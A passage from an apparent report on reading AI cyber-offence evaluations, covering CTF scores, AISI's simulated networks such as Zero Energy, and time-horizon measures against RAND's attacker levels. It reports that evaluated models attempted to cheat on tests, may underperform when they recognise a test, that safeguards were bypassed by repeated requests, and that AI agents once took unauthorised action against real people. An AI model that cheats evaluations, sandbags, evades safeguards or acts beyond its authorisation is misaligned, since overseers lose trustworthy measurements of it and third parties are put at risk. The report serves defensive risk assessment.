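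Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities, starting with reaching the vulnerable code, so a model can earn a good deal of credit without taking control of the target.

For a vector claim, the zero is more informative than the 32%, because crashing a program usually doesn't bring an attacker closer to the data. But zero out of 41 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can never succeed. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still score zero about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.07)^41 ≈ 0.05.

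ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw to exploit, so it fits RAND's row for patched flaws better than the row for zero-days, which an attacker has to find first.

The strongest models seem to have improved quickly after this, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same test. But Kimi K3, the weaker model, may matter more at OC1, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and Moonshot planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have.

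### Whether solving expert tasks makes a model worth an expert

A person who can solve expert tasks probably has an expert's other abilities too, because people acquire them together over years of work. A model may have learned to solve the tasks without acquiring those other abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as a lower bound on what a system can do, but cautions that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A 73% success rate supports predictions about similar tasks, but a real operation differs from a CTF in several ways.

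The most basic difference is that every CTF has a solution. Whoever wrote it put a weakness there, so the solver never wastes a week on a system that has none. Suppose that a model exploits 73% of systems containing a weakness of the kind tested, but only one system in ten contains such a weakness. The model would then break into

0.10 × 0.73 = 7.3%

of the systems it tried. On RAND's scale that is a feasibility score of 1, while 73% would be a 4. The one in ten is invented, and a defender would have to estimate the real figure for their own systems. It would fall as the defender patched software and rise as models learned to find subtler flaws.

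The model also starts with a clear goal and gets a clear signal when it succeeds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI tests on 71 CTFs in which the model received feedback after each submission on whether it had solved the task. A real intruder may not know whether a stolen file is the right one or whether a server is worth attacking.

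Nobody is defending the target, either, so a model can fail four times and succeed on the fifth attempt at no cost except tokens.

Finally, AISI's tiers apply to single tasks, but an expert's job also includes dividing work among colleagues and changing the plan when something fails. The longest task in AISI's suite would take an expert about 12 hours, while an OC2 operation lasts several weeks and an OC3 operation several months.

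CTF scores can also understate a model's usefulness to an attacker. Few people are experts in reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography at once, but one model can attempt tasks in all three. An attacker can also run many copies in parallel, without waiting the ten years it might take to train a human expert.

A high expert-tier score is good evidence that a model can do difficult, well-defined pieces of an attack. Such a model most helps attackers who can already do the remaining work, such as an OC2 professional who knows what to attack and can hand over the hardest technical steps. An OC1 amateur may have the same model but not know which task to give it.

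### What to record with every score

A score can be too high or too low for a particular attacker, depending on how the evaluator ran the test. The table shows the direction of the error for the five test conditions that matter most.

| Condition | The score is too low if | The score is too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The attacker can afford more tokens than the test allowed | The attacker can afford fewer |
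| Scaffold | The attacker has better software around the model | The attacker has worse software |
| Safeguards | They were on, and the attacker can get past them | They were off, and the attacker can't get past them |
| Internet access | It was off, since real attackers have it | It was on, and the model could look up a solution to the test |
| Number of attempts | It is an average per attempt, and the attacker can retry | It counts tasks solved at least once, and the attacker has one chance |

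Evaluators should also record the exact version of the model and the set of tasks, as the two Mythos Preview figures show.

#### Token budget

The token budget has received the most study. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test collections with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Recent models benefited more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

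AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *B* is the budget and *s* the success rate, this means

*s*(*B*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*,

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget is 25 times larger, which is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. An attacker who could pay for 100 million tokens would then succeed about 35% of the time. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%, and it is risky to extend it far beyond the budgets tested.

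A fixed token cap also distorts the comparison between tasks. As AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains, tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A model may fail one of these only because it ran out of tokens. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve across budgets. They point out that such a curve shows what attackers could achieve with large budgets and with small ones. A curve is much more useful than a single score for RAND's levels, because an evaluator can read off the success rate at the budget each level could afford.

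#### Scaffold and safeguards

A better scaffold can have an effect similar to a larger budget. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools. This raised the model's success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach 25% success, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens with the best scaffold as with an unoptimised one. An OC3 group could probably spend two weeks on such work, while an OC1 operation lasts only several days.

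Safeguards can lower a model's score because a refusal counts as a failure. When AISI tested open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when AISI repeated the request a few times. Closed models are harder to misuse, although by the end of 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may soon be able to use an equivalent open-weight model. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. If that gap lasts, a score measured with safeguards off indicates what attackers at every level may be able to use within months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

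#### Internet access

AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying this was standard in its cyber testing at the time of an incident in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Blog* lists an update on 1 October 2026 about security changes to its evaluations. Readers comparing scores from before and after that date should therefore check whether internet access was on.

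#### Number of attempts

Evaluators report results from repeated attempts in two ways. One is the average success rate per attempt, such as AISI's 73%. The other is pass@*k*, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

A model's average success rate alone doesn't determine its pass@*k*. Suppose one model has a 73% chance of solving each task. With five independent attempts per task, it would solve 99.9% of them at least once. Another model might solve 73% of the tasks every time and the rest never, so its pass@5 would still be 73%. Both would have the same published average, but the first would be far more dangerous if used by a patient attacker whom nobody was watching. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing results for each task.

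### Prohibited shortcuts and awareness of testing

A score's meaning also depends on whether the model solved the task as the evaluator intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being told to.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, each with 475 test runs:

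| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often. Asking the models was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

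These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 7.8% of Mythos Preview's successes were false. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. If every attempt had succeeded and gone unnoticed, Mythos Preview's score on the whole suite would have been at most 7.8 percentage points too high. The error at the expert tier could have been larger if the attempts were concentrated there.

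Other evaluators may have less time for such checks. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A score should count for less if the evaluator did not look for shortcuts, and even less if few models had solved the task.

A shortcut should count as a success if it would also work against a real target, because real attackers have no rules to follow. But a model that gets the answer through a weakness in the test itself has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, and a company's network doesn't contain that weakness.

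Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model that holds back gets a score that is too low. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more commonly told tests from real use than before, and concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests.

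Undetected shortcuts raise a score and deliberate underperformance lowers it, but evaluators cannot assume that the two effects cancel out. Evaluators can rule out most false successes by reading the record of each solved task. Showing from a failed attempt that the model could not have done better is much harder, so a low score is weak evidence that attackers would gain nothing from the model.

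## Reading results from simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task ends when the model finds the flag. In a real intrusion, the first weakness often leads to a machine that holds nothing of value. The attacker then has to look around, steal a login, move to another machine and repeat this until they reach the data. Cyber ranges include this chain, so their results are better evidence than single-task results for claims about whole operations.

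Long attacks are hard to complete because errors accumulate. Irregular's paper *CyScenarioBench* notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right with probability *r*, it completes the attack with probability *r*^32. At 96.3% per step, it completes 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% it completes 60%. The formula underestimates the completion rate on a range where the model can retry failed steps, but it shows how a slightly more reliable model can complete twice as many attacks.

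### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. TechInformed describes the attack as a largely sequential chain of 32 steps. The model must first do reconnaissance and break in through a website, then steal logins and move between machines, and finally compromise the company's software build system and take the data.

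The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the number of steps completed can make a model look closer to success than it is. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours of work that AISI then estimated for a human expert (43%). These figures are rough, since a later estimate for the whole range was 20 hours.

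With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average about 15.6 steps. Using the larger budget took no particular technical skill, so an OC1 amateur who could pay for the tokens would benefit as much as a professional.

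Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 could also be luck, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

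Results on the second range, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the newer version really was better. The range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The most recent models in AISI's seven-model comparison completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

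AISI acknowledged in April that both ranges lacked defenders and defensive tools. It concluded that undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish between the most capable models.

### How Zero Energy works

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the one without a planted route, and it simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture.

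The network has three separate parts, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own directory of accounts and permissions. Its defences include:

- single sign-on
- a dedicated workstation for administrators
- signed or encrypted internal traffic
- endpoint protection, which is security software on the individual machines

The model starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and prove it by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective.

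| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the source of the "five hours" in some headlines. Thesis9 points out that comparing those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

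GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which rules out a low success rate there but doesn't prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty.

The token budget also had a large effect here. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's cap for single tasks. If AISI had stopped every run at 73.1 million, about half the model's successes would have become failures, leaving it with a score of roughly 6 out of 12.

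Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is relevant to the expertise column of RAND's table because an attacker who can only apply known techniques gets stuck when they fail.

### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

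AISI lists several conditions that made the models' task easier than a real attack on a similar company:

- **Starting position.** A misconfigured router let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside.
- **No response team.** The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system monitored the network or responded to incidents.
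- **Protections switched off.** AISI turned off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. These features did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines.
- **Older software.** The systems had only the updates available before September 2026, while Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10–13 November.
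- **A narrow goal.** The models had to recover one password hash. They did not have to remove data, keep their access for months or cause damage.
- **No safeguards.** AISI tested the models without the restrictions that OpenAI applies to public users.

The misconfiguration matters most for RAND's levels. AISI says the models in effect started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Outside attackers from OC1 to OC3 start without one, so an evaluator should multiply the success rate on Zero Energy by the chance of getting a foothold. If an attacker gets a foothold in half of all operations, even a model that always succeeds from there has an overall success rate of only 50%.

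The head start was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Real companies also misconfigure routers, so a real attacker could get a similar lucky opening. But the result can't show how often the Astra models would have got in from outside a correctly configured network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Some differences from a real company could make the simulated network either easier or harder to attack. The network is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud identity provider, no real users and no old systems. An intruder has less to search, but also fewer people to deceive and fewer forgotten machines to exploit. Zorz quotes AISI's observation that most organisations rely on cloud services for identity and security, so skill in Zero Energy may not carry over fully to their networks.

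Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' technical skill but not for their success against a defended company, where a response team could stop attacks that succeeded in the range.

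The test is more direct evidence of the models' autonomy than of their uplift to a human attacker, which AISI did not measure. It demonstrates autonomy in the middle of an operation, from a foothold to control of the network.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer ranges

Only attackers who can get past OpenAI's restrictions could use the Astra models in this way, but anyone can download Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's model from June. Faisal (2026) gives the figures for three ranges in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

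| Range | Starting position | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network | 3 of 10, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with no login | 1 of 10 | None, with a best run of 21 steps out of 23 |
| Zero Energy | As described above | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software and signs its traffic, and weaker login methods are disabled. Doing Life Advanced adds software updates and accounts with fewer privileges. Its only opening is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. Both ranges have planted attack routes, and neither has a response team or a penalty for setting off alerts.

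The samples are too small to show which of the two models is better, but they are large enough to distinguish both from the Astra models. A model with a true success rate of 22% would have only about a 5% chance of failing all twelve Zero Energy attempts, while the Astra results point to rates several times higher. AISI concludes that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can compromise a well-secured network without known weaknesses.

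For attackers at OC1 and OC2, Kimi's three successes on Doing Life may matter more than Astra's twelve on Zero Energy. AISI tested Kimi as Moonshot released it, and it refused none of the tasks. An amateur would not need to bypass any safeguards, but would still need a foothold to match the conditions in Doing Life.

This gap in access may not last long. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. AISI expects open-weight models to match the capabilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

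### Several attempts at the same network

A 30% success rate sounds low, but an attacker who can try again has a much better chance. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83%.

The chance of at least one success in five attempts depends heavily on the true success rate per attempt, which is hard to estimate from only ten attempts. That chance is about 30% if the true rate is 7%, and more than 99% if it is 65%.

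Independence is plausible within a range because evaluators can start each attempt on a fresh copy of the same network, but real companies differ from one another. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half. Its average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts on a randomly chosen company succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) ≈ 49%. Repeating the attack doesn't help if the company has no weakness the model can exploit.

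Detection breaks the independence in another way. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the route, reset passwords and watch for the next attempt. In a simple model, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends with the defenders shutting the attacker out for good with probability *d*, or fails unnoticed. The chance of success within *n* attempts is then

*P* = *p* / (*p* + *d*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *d*)^*n*].

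With *p* at 30%, the results are as follows. The detection rates are invented.

| Chance per attempt that defenders shut the attacker out | Success within 5 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 75% |
| 40% | 43% | 43% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, every failure ends the operation, so the attacker gets only one attempt. Good defenders would also interrupt some attempts that would otherwise succeed, which lowers *p*. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, only 0.95^32 ≈ 19% of attempts would finish without one. GPT-6 Astra's weak results in Irregular's evasion tests suggest that detection would be a serious obstacle even for a model that handles the technical steps well.

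Detection matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into. He can move on to another company, and the first company's defenders may never warn it. The 83% figure is therefore more realistic for an opportunistic criminal attacking many similar companies than for a state service that wants one particular company's data.

### Tests with simulated staff and monitoring

Other designs add some of what AISI's ranges leave out. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular analyses real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which are maps of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds new, private networks around them, so that models can't rely on remembered solutions. The benchmark has three levels:

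- a single task
- a path, which is one branch of the tree
- a campaign, which is a full attack with several possible routes

These networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are to deception. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. This adds social engineering, one of RAND's attack vectors, which AISI's ranges don't cover because they have no real users. The simulated networks also let testers record whether a model gives up, takes a wrong branch or acts on a false picture of the network.

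Irregular wants the benchmark to show whether a model could guide a beginner through a whole attack. A model that completes a whole attack alone probably could, but only a trial with beginners would show how often they misunderstood its instructions or gave it the wrong goal. Irregular also acknowledges that simulated networks can't fully reproduce human behaviour or how real defences change, and that the benchmark does not yet fully cover several AI agents working together.

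*AgentCyberRange* makes its ranges and the software for running and checking tests available to other researchers, who can reproduce the results. As of June 2026, the models in the study could find weaknesses, exploit them and extend a compromise to other parts of a network, but they could not yet reliably carry out complete attacks. The Zero Energy results have since superseded that finding for networks without a response team. Later models may also have seen the solutions to public ranges in training, a risk that private ranges avoid.

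### How the ranges compare with RAND's target

None of AISI's ranges exactly matches the average technology company that RAND's feasibility scores assume as the target.

| Range | Technical protection compared with RAND's target | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weaker | Planted route, starts inside, no response |
| Cooling Tower | Hard to compare, since the target is an industrial system | Starts inside, no response |
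| Doing Life | Probably similar | Planted route, starts inside, no response |
| Doing Life Advanced | Similar or somewhat stronger | Planted website flaw, starts outside, no response |
| Zero Energy | Probably stronger, despite the protections switched off | No planted route, effectively starts inside, no response |

These comparisons are judgements, because RAND does not describe the average company's defences in enough detail to check each one. Success on The Last Ones probably overstates a model's chances against RAND's target. Success on Zero Energy could understate the model's technical chances while overstating its chances of getting in from outside and staying unnoticed. Doing Life Advanced is the closest match for an outside attacker, if the company's website has a comparable flaw.

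An operation on RAND's scale can also allow time for more than one range attempt. An OC1 operation lasts several days, long enough for four of GPT-6.2 Astra's median-length Zero Energy runs in a row, and more if the attacker runs copies in parallel. An evaluator who converts the success rate of a single attempt directly into a feasibility score will therefore often set the score too low.

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in one of ten attempts on Doing Life Advanced, and a 10% chance of success is a feasibility score of 1. With five independent, unnoticed attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 41%, which is a score of 3. If defenders shut the attacker out in 20% of attempts, the chance falls to 28% and the score to 2. The score therefore depends on a detection rate that no test on AISI's ranges has measured.

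## Converting performance into skilled labour-hours

A model's success rate on one simulated network applies only to that network. RAND defines its levels partly by how many people an attacker has and how long they work, so comparing a model with those levels requires a unit that applies to both. The usual unit is the time a skilled person would take to do the same work.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a measure in skilled labour-hours called the time horizon. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

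### How evaluators measure a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its quality checks.
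2. The model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. The evaluators fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. On this scale, going from 1 hour to 2 is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If *t* is the task length, *h*₅₀ the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then

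*P*(success at length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*₅₀)^*b*).

When *t* equals *h*₅₀, the chance is 1/2. To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8. Then (*t* / *h*₅₀)^*b* = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, and so

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ × 4^(−1/*b*).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on a set of mostly software tasks. METR's figures for this model imply a *b* of about 0.6, which puts its 80% horizon at 12 × 4^(−1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% figure. If the curve were steeper, with a *b* of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability, which matters to an attacker who gets only one chance.

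The curve's steepness is hard to measure because it depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but they made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than 2 hours. A change of an hour or two in a published horizon may therefore be weak evidence about the model.

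A horizon also doesn't measure how long a model takes. METR finds that when models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. That baseline suits an outside attacker, who also has to learn how the target's systems work. An insider who already knows them would be faster.

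### Two series for hacking tasks

AISI and Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, have both published horizons for hacking. Their estimates of how fast these horizons grow are below, with METR's software series for comparison.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
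| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |

AISI mainly reports 80% horizons, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under this cap, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The 4.7-month figure covers models since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

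Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so there were too few failures to show at what task length their success rate would drop. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

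The Lyptus series grew out of a hobby project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. The human times probably explain part of the gap. For the hardest tasks, Peters used the fastest team's time in the original competition, which is shorter than a typical expert would need and so makes the horizon too low. Peters estimated most of the other times with an AI model's help, and gave each tested model only one attempt per task.

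Peters later planned a larger study with Jack Payne that would include repeated runs and time estimates from a paid professional. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters recounts how the work led to the founding of Lyptus. The Lyptus study, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

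When Lyptus raised the token limit fivefold, to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, new models would take about ten months to match that gain. An attacker who can afford five times as many tokens could therefore be about that far ahead of the published trend.

Some of that gain may come from a second attempt, because *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the larger budget as a re-run of the tasks the model had failed. Still, AISI's own tests with larger budgets also showed gains.

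The AISI horizons are measured at an 80% success rate and the Lyptus horizons at 50%, so they are not directly comparable. If the Lyptus curve were as steep as METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes.

These figures are all out of date for the strongest models of December 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that, as of October, METR listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 and no 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AISI's December report on Zero Energy states that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April, so the published hacking horizons are probably far too short for either Astra model.

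### RAND's levels in person-hours

RAND gives a head count and a rough duration for each level. The conversion to hours assumes that everyone works full time, with an 8-hour day, a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year, which makes a month about 167 hours. RAND doesn't put numbers on "several" or "years", so in the table "several" means three to six and "years" means two to five.

| Level | People | Hours per person | Total person-hours |
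|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 24–48 | 24–48 |
| OC2 | 1 | 120–240 | 120–240 |
| OC3 | 10 | 500–1,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 4,000–10,000 | 4–10 million |

The horizons are much shorter than these totals. Even the shortest OC1 operation takes 24 hours, twice METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and Lyptus's horizon is 10.5 hours. Taken literally, the comparison would rank these models below a lone amateur.

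Comparing hours alone is misleading because it ignores skill. AISI estimates that a human expert needs about 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is less than the 24 to 48 hours an amateur at OC1 has. But the later steps need specialist knowledge, and RAND's amateur has only "some limited professional expertise" in security.

Treating an expert's hour and an amateur's hour as the same unit is a mistake. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours and an amateur *k* times as long, the amateur can finish within 48 hours only if 20*k* ≤ 48, so *k* can be at most 2.4. An amateur might never finish the hardest steps, in which case no value of *k* would apply.

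METR calculates a task's length by averaging only the times of people who finish it. If ten people try a task, nine give up and the tenth finishes in three hours, the task counts as three hours long. The length therefore shows how long the task takes people who have the skill to finish it, but not how rare that skill is. METR lists accounting for failed attempts as a reasonable change that it has not yet made.

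A better rule is to place a task at the lowest level that has both the skill and the hours for it:

*L*(task) = max(*L*(skill), *L*(hours)).

The estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones would place it at OC1. The skill required would place it at OC2 if one broadly capable professional knows enough for all 32 steps, or at OC3 if the specialist steps need a team. The attack therefore belongs at OC2 or OC3, and the hours estimate doesn't help to decide between them.

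### Task length, total labour and parallel copies

Attackers with AI can run many copies of a model, so it is tempting to multiply the copies by the horizon and compare the result with the table. This mixes up three quantities:

- **Task length** is the time one expert would need for a single connected piece of work. A time horizon measures this.
- **Total labour** is the sum of the expert hours in all the pieces of an operation. The last column of the table measures this.
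- **The number of copies** determines how much of the work can go on at once.

Total labour is the easiest of RAND's requirements for an AI user to match. If we assume that a model works three times as fast as an expert and runs day and night, one copy does 168 × 3 ≈ 500 expert-hours of work in a week. Ten copies do about 5,000, which is the low end of OC3. This count includes work that fails, and the cost of running the copies has to be calculated separately.

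But those 5,000 hours may consist of 5,000 separate one-hour tasks. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Some attack work divides in this way. An attacker can have one copy of a model search each of a thousand programs for flaws, or check a thousand companies for the same unpatched server. The searches don't depend on one another, little is lost if one fails, and one find may be enough. In such work, many short successes do add up, and an amateur with enough copies could match a large team's labour.

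An intrusion into one company is much harder to divide. What the attacker should do on the fourth machine depends on what they found on the third, so a thousand copies can't all start at once. Let *W* be the total labour, *N* the number of copies and *C* the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, with *W* and *C* in hours at the copies' working speed. The operation then takes at least

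max(*C*, *W* / *N*)

hours. If an operation needs 5,000 hours of work, including a chain of 200 hours, a hundred copies need at least 200 hours. Adding another hundred copies doesn't shorten it.

That chain is also a 200-hour task at human speed, and the model has to be able to complete it. Opus 4.6's curve would give a success rate of about 16%, but none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so at 200 hours the curve is a guess.

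Successes on short tasks also don't add up to a completed project when nobody can tell whether each piece of work succeeded, because later work then builds on hidden mistakes. And someone has to divide the project into short tasks. An OC2 professional may be able to do this, but an amateur has to rely on the model. GPT-6 Astra could direct up to 64 subagents in OpenAI's tests, so some models can at least manage parallel work on a technical problem.

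Multiplying short-task success rates is no better than adding up the hours. Opus 4.6's curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task. If a 20-hour attack were 20 such tasks in a row, with no chance to fix a failure, the model would finish it only 0.82^20 ≈ 2% of the time. The same curve gives 42% for a single 20-hour task. One reason for the difference is that a model can notice and repair its mistakes within a long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* names reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes as main reasons horizons have grown.

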